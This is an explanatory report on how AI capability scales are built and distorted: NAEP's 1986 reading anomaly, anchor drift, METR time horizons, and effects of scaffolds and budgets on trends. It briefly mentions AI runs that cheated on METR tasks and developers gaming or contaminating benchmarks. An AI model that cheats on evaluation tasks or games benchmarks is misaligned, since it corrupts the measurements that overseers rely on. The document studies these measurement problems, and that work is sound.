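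Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out changes in the way NAEP gave the test, or tell from the existing data how much those changes had affected scores. An outside panel still blamed those changes. According to Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, the panel noted that students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and had answered more background questions. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented. She thought the decline in reading scores was real and that a shift away from phonics teaching might have contributed to it.

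To settle the matter, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to students in 1988. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that the steep drops probably arose because NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context. A slight decline remained at all three ages, followed by a recovery in 1988, and they admitted that they did not fully understand these results. Their best-known advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and they also recommended using a new item to measure long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

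Item response theory assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the test-taker's ability and the item. But according to *Context Effects*, part of NAEP's technical documentation, an item's position, its neighbours and the time limit always have some effect too. These effects matter most when the change being measured is small. In AI testing, an item's context includes the prompt, the scaffold and the inference budget, and testers have changed these far more than NAEP changed its reading test.

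Subtracting a fixed number of points from the 1986 results might not have corrected them. The panel found a much wider gap between strong and weak readers in 1986 than in 1984, and suggested that the new conditions had hurt weaker readers most. Changes in elicitation also have uneven effects, since a larger budget helps some models more than others.

AI evaluators could easily copy NAEP's remedy of giving the test both ways to the same kind of students. For example, Epoch AI could have measured the effect of its February 2026 upgrade to the SWE-bench Verified scaffold by running a few older models with both scaffolds. With five models scoring around 50% on 500 items, the chance error in the average effect would be no more than about three percentage points. But a newer model might gain more or less from the upgrade than those five did.

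### How an error at one link spreads

In the three-model example, giving the bridge model a better scaffold on test B alone raises its score there from 12% to 27%. This lowers both test B's estimated difficulty and model 3's estimated capability from 2 to 1.5.

The error in model 3's position also affects later tests and models. Suppose model 3 scores 12% on a still harder test C, and a newer model 4 scores 50% on it. Test C and model 4 should both be at 3, but test C's position depends on model 3's, so both end up half a unit too low, at 2.5. The same happens to every later model placed on the scale through test B, even if its own testing was faultless.

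The opposite mistake is probably more common. Testers adopt a better scaffold for new models but keep the old scores. Model 3 then comes out too high instead of too low. The table shows both mistakes, with model 1 at 0 throughout.

| Who has the better scaffold | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| The bridge model, on test B | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| The bridge model on test B, then model 3 on test C | 1.5 | 2.0 |
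| Model 3, on test B | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Model 3 on test B, then model 4 on test C | 2.5 | 4.0 |

A mistake at one link produces a false step in the scores at that date, and progress after it looks normal. If the same mistake is repeated at every link, it changes the trend. In the last row, the distance from model 1 to model 4 is a third too large, and no one could detect the error from the scores alone.

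More anchors can reduce the error from a shifted link and help reveal the shift. If a second bridge model, as capable as the first, took test B without the better scaffold and scored 12%, the fit would place B near 1.75 and halve the error. The gap between the two bridge models' scores would also show the analyst that something had changed. If both had received the better scaffold, there would be no such gap.

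### Treating a changed benchmark as a new one

Zhang and colleagues needed a stable capability scale to measure how fast an AI model loses market share as rivals improve. Their scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs a common set of benchmarks on most available models and combines the results into an index. The index could not serve as the scale because it has had three named versions since 2024, and the company has also rescaled it at least five times without changing its name. After a revision, the typical model's index value was between 0.56 and 0.88 times its previous value. At a ratio of 0.7, a model that scored 50 before a revision would score 35 after it, so a new model scoring 50 would be much better than an old one that scored 50 before the revision.

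The researchers compared successive archived copies of the company's results on individual benchmarks. They treated a benchmark as a new item whenever more than half of the models in both copies had different scores and the median change was at least one percentage point. After dropping items with fewer than 15 scored models, they had 40 items from 33 benchmarks and ratings.

A benchmark split in this way is no longer a common item linking the periods before and after the change, so the link has to come from models tested in both periods. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o, for instance, has scores on 17 items from 2024 to 2026. This works only if a model's capability stays constant, so when developers reused a product name for updated weights, Zhang and colleagues counted the updated version as a separate model.

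The rule protects well against the NAEP problem when a tester reruns most models under new conditions. The old and new scores become separate items, each with its own difficulty, so a shift that affects all models alike does no harm. The rule protects much less well when the tester uses the new conditions only for new models, because the old scores don't change, the median change is zero, and the benchmark remains a single item. The rule would also miss a series of changes of less than a point each.

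As a check, the researchers repaired the company's index. Their regression gave each model a fixed quality and each archived copy its own rescaling factor, estimated from models that appeared both before and after a revision. The repaired index ranked models almost exactly as the item-based scale did (correlation 0.99). When they replaced their scale with the ECI, their estimate of how fast rivals' progress erodes a model's market share changed by only about 3%. Both checks suggest that the main result does not depend on one way of building the scale, but they can't rule out an error that all three scales share, such as a general rise in testing effort.

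### Auditing the anchors

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured how fast the price of AI services has fallen for a given level of capability. Its capability scale covers 782 models and 64 benchmarks. Zhu fit ten anchor benchmarks first, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while placing everything else on the scale. Fitting everything at once would have let new benchmarks with few scores distort the scale.

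Zhu decided in advance how to choose anchors. A benchmark needed at least ten scores from models released before 1 July 2024 and at least ten from models released after it, and the later models' scores had to have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points. The second condition was meant to exclude saturated tests, but small and weak later models also add to the spread. HellaSwag, a 2019 test of common-sense sentence completion, qualified even though at least half of the most capable models were already within five points of a perfect score in 2023.

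The audit asked whether each anchor was equally hard for earlier and later models of the same capability. A change in this respect is *drift*. To measure it, Zhu added a term to the usual formula. In the notation of the benchmark formula, it is

$$\text{log-odds of score}(m,b) = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b - \gamma_b\, g_m)$$

where $g_m$ is 1 for models in the later group and 0 for the others, and $\gamma_b$ is the drift of benchmark $b$. If $\gamma_b$ is −0.5, the benchmark is half a unit easier for the later group. The test also allowed for curvature near the top of the scale, where saturation can look like drift.

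Zhu ran the test in two ways. The first compared models released before the benchmark with those released after it, since only the later ones could have trained on its items. The second grouped models by release year.

| Anchor | Before and after the benchmark's release | By year of the model's release |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | too few earlier models | drift |
| WinoGrande | too few earlier models | drift |
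| ARC Challenge | too few earlier models | drift |
| HellaSwag | too few earlier models | drift |
| GSM8K | too few earlier models | drift |
| GPQA Diamond | too few earlier models | drift |
| MATH Level 5 | too few earlier models | no clear drift |
| OTIS Mock AIME | drift | no clear drift |
| WeirdML | drift | no clear drift |
| METR time horizons | drift | too few later models |

Nine of the ten anchors failed at least one test. The exception, MATH Level 5, narrowly passed the only test that could be run on it, with a p-value of 0.059.

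Zhu regards the six failures in the last column as consistent with contamination, but notes that models from different years also differ in other ways. One difference is training on the test task, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues detected on two of the six, MMLU and GSM8K. Such training would produce drift even if no test items leaked. Elicitation is another possible cause, because developers choose their own prompts and settings, and they reported 40% of the scores on the ten anchors, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks.

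This kind of audit can detect only anchors that moved relative to the rest of the scale. If better elicitation had raised newer models' scores on all benchmarks by the same amount in capability units, the fit would have counted the whole gain as capability, and no anchor would have shown drift. Because six of the nine anchors failed, it is also hard to tell whether those six moved or the other three did.

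Zhu then removed the six anchors that had failed the second test and refitted the scale. The models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the distances between them changed. Distances can change without affecting the ranking at all. For example, models at 0, 1 and 2 have the same order as models at 0, 1 and 4.

The price index depended on those distances. Taking the capability estimates at face value, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 59% a year with all ten anchors and by about 32% a year without the six. The rates differed because the new spacing changed the estimated relationship between capability and price. In the earliest 13 months of data, one standard deviation of extra capability went with a price about 3.5 times as high on the original scale, but only 1.3 times as high on the new one. The growth in the average capability of the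 models on sale was less sensitive to the change, at about 1.5 standard deviations on both scales.

The effect was smaller under Zhu's preregistered method, which allows for uncertainty in each model's capability. The annual fall then went from about 40% to about 29%, a difference that chance could explain. The second scale was also flawed, because three of its four remaining anchors had failed the first test. The comparison shows that the choice of anchors can change a scale's spacing considerably, but it can't show which spacing is right.

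### Changing the anchor and testing for gaming

Ho and colleagues called WinoGrande their "anchor", and their estimates barely changed when other benchmarks replaced it. This was almost bound to happen, because the same scores stay in the fit whichever benchmark sets the scale's zero and unit. Apart from a slight effect of regularization, changing the benchmark only relabels the scale. The check confirms that the calculation is stable, but it doesn't test for drift.

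Dropping benchmarks altogether is more informative. Ho and colleagues randomly dropped benchmarks 100 times, and the estimated rate of frontier progress mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, with a median of 0.54. The trend therefore does not depend on a few benchmarks. However, this check would miss drift in the same direction across most benchmarks, because a random selection of them would have drifted too.

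Their third check looked for gaming, in which developers tune models to particular benchmarks or report only flattering results. The researchers counted a benchmark as a possible target if any of eight leading developers had ever published a score on it. Using benchmarks created since 2024, they estimated every model's capability twice, once from nine possible targets and once from ten benchmarks that none of the eight had reported. They needed one benchmark in both sets to put the two estimates on the same scale, and they repeated the comparison with different shared benchmarks.

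On average, models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year (two months) of progress, but at their rate of 0.55 units a year it is about 2.6 months. They split the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance would produce such a gap. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the difference was not statistically significant.

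This is weak evidence that gaming is rare. With only 19 benchmarks, random splits often produce gaps of this size, so a real effect of two or three months would be hard to detect. The definition of a target is also loose, since a benchmark counts if one developer published one score on it. And if tuning had raised every model's scores on the reported benchmarks equally, the fit would have rated those benchmarks as easier and shown no gap. An equal boost would be harmless, but one that grew with each generation would make progress look faster than it was, and an average over all models can't show whether that happened.

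## Human working time as the unit of measurement

Item response theory estimates how hard a task is from the results of the AI models that attempted it, so a drifting anchor can distort the whole scale. METR instead measures difficulty by timing human experts on each task, then fits each AI's success rate against those times. Each AI's score is its *time horizon*, the task length, in human expert working time, at which the fit predicts that the AI will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

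### How METR calculates a time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the task suite that METR used in the first half of 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task comes with instructions and a program that checks whether an answer is right.

METR pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. It uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no valid human time. Because the professionals start without any knowledge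 of the project, METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and expects people who know the project to be faster.

The AI then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, with a scaffold and budget that METR chooses for it. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI cheated and rescore them. The measurement does not include the time the AI takes, which is usually several times less than a person's when it succeeds.

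Finally, METR fits a curve for each AI, giving less weight to tasks that have many close relatives in the suite:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ is the AI's slope, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the benchmark formula. When $t = h$, the bracketed term is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$.

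The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers. A chance of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so

$$\left(\frac{h}{t_{80}}\right)^{\beta} = 4 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t_{80} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The two differ by a factor of about 5.5, which implies a slope of 0.81. With that slope, GPT-5's predicted chance of success is 98% on a one-minute task, 66% on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task.

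Both horizons come from one curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out that doing better on very hard tasks can lower an AI's 80% horizon, because it makes the curve shallower. The curve also gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but that number is unreliable. Kwa estimates that measuring it properly would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken.

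An AI with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the pattern is general, with an AI's repeated attempts at a task all having the same result 83% of the time. The figure would have been about 60% if human time were all that mattered and the attempts were independent, so something else clearly affects which tasks an AI can do.

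METR estimates the error range by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between two AI models are somewhat more precise, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both.

### What human time replaces, and what that assumes

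METR's formula is almost the two-parameter model from item response theory, with $\ln h$ as the AI's ability and $\ln t$ as the item's difficulty. Each AI has its own slope, whereas in the usual version each item does. The important change is that the difficulties are known before the fit instead of being estimated by it.

Using human working time as the unit has practical advantages for comparisons across years. METR can fit each AI separately, so a new model's results never change an old model's horizon, whereas they can change an old model's score in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR also doesn't need a bridge model, because minutes can be used both for an early model that can only do tasks lasting a few seconds and for a 2026 model that fails only on tasks lasting hours. A horizon of two hours is also meaningful to people who have never seen the tasks, unlike an ECI score of 140.

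In exchange, the scale depends on human time being a good stand-in for difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian list the conditions for any scale of this kind:

- The tasks represent the work that the scale is supposed to be about.
- One number per AI and one per task are enough to describe who succeeds at what.
- Human time has the same meaning on every task, and the testers measure it well.
- Human time predicts which tasks the AI will fail.
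- An equal step in (log) human time adds about the same difficulty everywhere on the scale, or the analyst can correct for it where it doesn't.

Human time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks as a whole, but much less well elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships on video-understanding tasks, which METR itself tested, and on a broad range of tasks from the labour market. Kwa mentions that on SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with the AI's success rate. Price ought to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and Kwa still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

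Where the relationship does hold, the horizon can differ greatly between kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and it treats the horizon as a summary of one benchmark, with a value that depends on the choice of human baseline. So "the time horizon of GPT-5" is short for its horizon on METR's suite.

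Like the benchmark formula, METR's has no term for elicitation, so a scaffold that raises an AI's success rate also lengthens its horizon.

### METR's review of its own choices

In March 2026, METR's Alexander Barry published an analysis of how much the results depended on METR's statistical choices. A mistake in METR's fitting procedure prompted the analysis. The procedure had included a regularization term that penalised steep slopes, and removing the term cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

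A small change in slope can matter this much when few tasks are long enough to show where a strong AI's success rate falls to 50%. Suppose the AI solves 90% of one-hour tasks. Its odds on those tasks are 9 to 1, so its horizon is $9^{1/\beta}$ hours, where $\beta$ is the slope. That is 9 hours with a slope of 1 and 15.6 hours with a slope of 0.8. For a weak AI, a shallower slope shortens the horizon instead. If it solves 10% of one-hour tasks, its horizon is 6.7 minutes with a slope of 1 and 3.8 minutes with a slope of 0.8. An artificially shallow curve therefore exaggerates the progress from weak models to strong ones. In METR's case the exaggeration was modest, since a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling.

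The newest models' horizons were still almost as sensitive to the slope after the mistake was corrected. Barry took the corrected data for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This could only raise the model's success rate, but its 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the predicted odds of success on a one-minute task are 720 to 1. AI models occasionally fail such tasks, and each failure greatly worsens the fit of a curve that gave it so little probability. The best fit therefore has a shallower slope (about 0.6 for Opus 4.6, judging by its two horizons), which lowers the odds on a one-minute task to about 50 to 1 and moves the 50% point out to 12 hours.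 Without the short failures the slope can rise above 0.9, so the 12-hour estimate depended on a few failures on tasks that take minutes.

Barry tried about a dozen other ways of relating success to task length. Some capped the success rate at 99.5%, some used curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, and some assumed no particular shape. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. He also tested how well each curve predicted results on task families he had left out of the fit. The best was a logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models, which suggests that METR's data are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each model. With this curve, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

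The next check was for contamination. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks with their solutions, so a model could have seen them in training. Removing these tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10% for most models, but it cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on any of them, and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other tasks of this type. Its scores may therefore reflect real ability, though a few tasks still accounted for several hours of its horizon.

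Barry was least sure about errors in the human times. He estimated that 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of 4. With this much noise, the tasks that appear longest tend to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Counting every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent horizons by 10–15%. Barry also added more noise to the times, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested a reduction of 25–40% for Opus 4.6 with METR's standard curve, although he could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

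| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve, regularization corrected | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
| Every attempt below 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h | over 2 h |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Standard curve, adjusted for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
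| Private tasks only, adjusted for noisy human times | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Almost every alternative lowers the 50% horizon. Barry found that reasonable choices generally stay within METR's error range, but this is partly because the range is so wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon in the last row of the table is only just inside this range. Two other curves that Barry tried on the private tasks with the noise adjustment gave 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes, just below it.

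Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these statistical choices. Tasks of a given length differ in topic and tidiness, and the suite has too few of them for the differences to average out.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on results from the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve $f$ (a *spline*) that can bend but never turn downwards:

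$$\text{log-odds of success} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

$\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI $j$, and all the AIs share the same $\beta$ and $f$. If $f$ is a straight line, this is METR's formula with a shared slope. A second version is a full item response model, in which each task's difficulty is $f(\log_2 t)$ plus one random deviation for the task's family and another for the task itself, so a task can be harder or easier than its length suggests.

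The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes 3. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

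The evidence for the bend is fairly good. Nguyen and Fithian fitted both versions on four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both versions did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from six models with horizons of 2–15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis barely changes the most recent horizons.

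The flat stretch may be a feature of work of that length in general, or only of the tasks METR chose. METR's shortest tasks come from a separate collection, and a change in the type of task could produce a bend like this.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ without converting them to minutes. After being stretched and shifted to fit METR's chart, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's straight line had averaged over the bend. It is therefore safer to read METR's chart as a capability scale on a logarithmic axis than as a literal statement that a certain model could do 10-minute tasks.

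### Why doubling times move less than horizons

METR's best-known result is the rate at which models' time horizons grow. Kwa estimates that the horizon doubles every six to seven months over the long run, and considers this rate more important than any particular model's horizon. The rate is also much less sensitive to errors in the human times.

METR treats each task's human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, instead allowed for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the tasks that no human completed, and carried that uncertainty through to the results. This widened METR's intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In every variation, though, the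 doubling time changed by less than 10%.

This is what one would expect from the arithmetic. If the trend is exponential with doubling time $D$, the horizon at date $d$ satisfies

$$\ln h(d) = A + \frac{\ln 2}{D}\, d$$

If METR had hired people who were half as fast, every task length would double and so would every horizon. That adds $\ln 2$ to $A$ and leaves $D$ alone. The speed of METR's professionals, the type of average and the treatment of failed attempts all have mostly this kind of effect. Counting failed attempts, for instance, raised horizons by 28–47%, because a person who gives up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. METR leaves them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. (This correction is about as large as Barry's noise adjustment for Opus 4.6 and goes in the opposite direction.)

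An error in the estimated human times alters the doubling time only if it varies with task length, and even then the effect is small over the full range. METR's tasks run from about a second to 30 hours, a factor of roughly 100,000, or 16.6 doublings. If METR estimated the shortest tasks correctly but overestimated the longest by a factor of two, the true range would be 15.6 doublings and the true doubling time would be about 6% longer.

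Over a short period the same error matters much more. Growth from a one-hour to a twelve-hour horizon is 3.6 doublings. If the twelve-hour figure should be six hours, there were only 2.6, and the doubling time was 39% longer than it seemed. Kwa passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler adds that if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks relative to the easy ones, though this can't be tested with the public data. So the evidence for a particular doubling time in the past year is considerably weaker than the strong evidence for exponential growth over many years.

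### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were long enough. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for public models on a new task suite. It also fits a separate capability index, the MCI, with its own statistical model. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The lengths of the added tasks are estimates, so the doubts about human times apply even more strongly to them.

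*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at a doubling time of seven months. These figures date from November, but Kwa had written in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months, or one doubling every 3.5 months.

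The two rates differ enough to change forecasts. In its original paper, METR extended the long-run trend and predicted a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the horizon starts at 40 hours in late 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours about seven months later, in mid-2027. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, made a forecast that allowed for some acceleration. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. The reported 40-hour horizon is near the high end of her forecast, though it comes from a different suite than the one she had in mind.

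METR also tested work that requires judgement, and the models did much worse. The models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. They also scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the central question as how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to define. Nearly all the tasks in the earlier suite were checkable, and developers can train models directly on such tasks. A week-long horizon on them is weak evidence of how much of a researcher's week an AI could take over.

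Better timing will not solve a further problem with very long horizons, which is that people seldom do a task of several months alone and without feedback. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project who has a manager checking in, or someone working entirely alone. METR could not distinguish the two with its earlier suite, which had no tasks that involved talking to a person. Nguyen and Fithian add that even if METR can build and time much longer tasks, difficulty may not keep rising linearly with the logarithm of human time. If there were another flat stretch, a modest gain in ability would produce a sudden jump in horizons.

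### Converting capability scores into time horizons

Ho and colleagues' comparison of their capability scale with METR's horizons gives a formula for converting one into the other:

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

$C$ is capability on their original scale, where GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scores 2.65. This gives an exponent of 5.20 and a horizon of about 180 minutes, compared with the 137 minutes that METR measured. For the original GPT-4, which scores 1.60, the formula gives 3.8 minutes, compared with the 4 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian quote from METR's data.

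The overestimate of about a third for GPT-5's horizon corresponds to a small difference on the capability scale. A capability of 2.57 would have given the measured horizon exactly. That is 0.08 below the estimate, or less than two months of progress at the frontier's average rate of 0.55 units a year. Small errors in $C$ likewise become large errors in the horizon, so an estimate of $C$ that is 0.1 too high gives a horizon that is 45% too long.

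The formula also links the two rates of progress. The horizon doubles whenever $C$ rises by $\ln 2 / 3.69$, or 0.19 units (roughly 5 points on the ECI), which takes 4.1 months at 0.55 units a year. Although this estimate comes mostly from benchmarks that nobody timed, it is much closer to METR's recent doubling time than to its long-run one. This gives the faster rate some support, but only limited support, because METR's horizons helped to set the 3.69.

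Forecasters have used such conversions to estimate horizons for models METR has not tested. Naam (2026) objects to this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares horizons converted from the ECI with figures OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The choice of curve can't explain a gap that large, since it changed the 80% horizon by a factor of two at most in Barry's analysis. The kind of task probably explains more of it. METR's earlier tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, and METR has repeatedly found that AI models do worse on messier work. A converted horizon is at best a prediction of what METR would have measured on its own suite. For models beyond the range of the original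 data, it also assumes that the linear relationship between capability and the logarithm of the horizon continues to hold.

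## How much testing effort changes a score

In both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, any score gain from a better scaffold or a bigger budget counts as part of the model's capability. Since 2024 several groups have measured the size of these gains, mostly on recent models. Whether the gains grow, shrink or stay the same from one model generation to the next matters more for trends, but the evidence on that is more limited and differs by kind of effort.

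### The parts of elicitation

Testers can vary five things separately:

- the prompt, including worked examples and instructions to reason
- the scaffold and its tools
- the inference budget for one attempt
- the number of attempts, and what the model learns between them
- fine-tuning, a small amount of extra training before the test

The parts depend on each other. A budget of 10 million tokens does nothing for a model whose scaffold stops it after 50 messages.

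Goemans and colleagues sort the improvements possible without a better base model into three kinds. *Inference gain* comes from more computing during the test, through larger budgets or repeated attempts. *Systems gain* comes from prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. *Asset gain* comes from resources that developers and testers don't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware. Benchmark scores hardly reflect asset gain, so even a best-effort score may understate what a government could do with the same model.

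The paper leaves standard post-training out of all three. *Post-training* is the training a developer adds after text prediction, for example to make a model follow instructions and use tools. Goemans and colleagues also expect simple aids to help less as models improve, while complex systems with many tools and steps may help more. They support this with examples but no measurements. It is still a useful guess to test because, if correct, different kinds of effort would affect trends in opposite ways.

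### Shifting a trend and tilting it

Let $g$ be the yearly gain in frontier capability when testers use some low, fixed level of effort, and let $E(d)$ be what extra effort adds for a model released at date $d$. The measured capability is then

$$M(d) = C_0 + g\,d + E(d)$$

and it grows each year by $g$ plus the yearly change in $E$. If extra effort adds the same amount to every model, that change is zero, and the whole trend line shifts upwards with its slope intact. If extra effort adds more to newer models, the line tilts and becomes steeper. If it adds less to them, the line becomes flatter.

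| Elicitation | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort throughout | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| High effort, which always adds 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| High effort, which adds 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| High effort, which adds 0.4, then 0.2, then nothing | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Low effort, then medium (adds 0.2), then high (adds 0.4) | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

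The last row is a customary-effort comparison. Every model in it would respond to effort in the same way, but testers use more effort each year, and the line tilts as much as in the third row. So even if effort affects every model equally, it distorts the trend unless testers use the same amount each year.

Effort can also help some models more than others for reasons unrelated to their age. This scatters the points around the trend line, which makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it.

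"The same amount" here means the same in capability units or log-odds, but most of the studies below report percentage points. Adding 1 in log-odds raises a score from 2% to 5%, from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. As successive models score higher on a benchmark, a scaffold's effect in percentage points will therefore grow and then shrink, even if its effect in log-odds stays the same.

### Two early measurements

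In its March 2024 experiments, METR compared how much OpenAI's post-training and METR's own engineering improved GPT-4's performance on 195 varied tasks that METR had not used to develop its agents. With METR's simplest scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the post-trained version from June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR's most elaborate scaffold raised the success rate to 38%, but this improvement was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the finished agent did.

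METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has trained a model competently for this kind of work, others cannot easily make it much more capable. The 25-point gain from post-training may be an overestimate, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. A scaffold can also easily do worse than a simple one. Two well-known open-source agents, AutoGPT and one based on LangChain, scored noticeably lower than METR's simplest agent using the same model.

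A year later, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold with three tools and a limit of 50 messages. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%, a gain of 29 points, or 1.2 in log-odds, compared with 0.4 for METR's improvements. The two gains aren't directly comparable because METR's engineers worked without seeing the test, whereas a leaderboard shows the best of many teams' attempts at a known benchmark, often with separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again.

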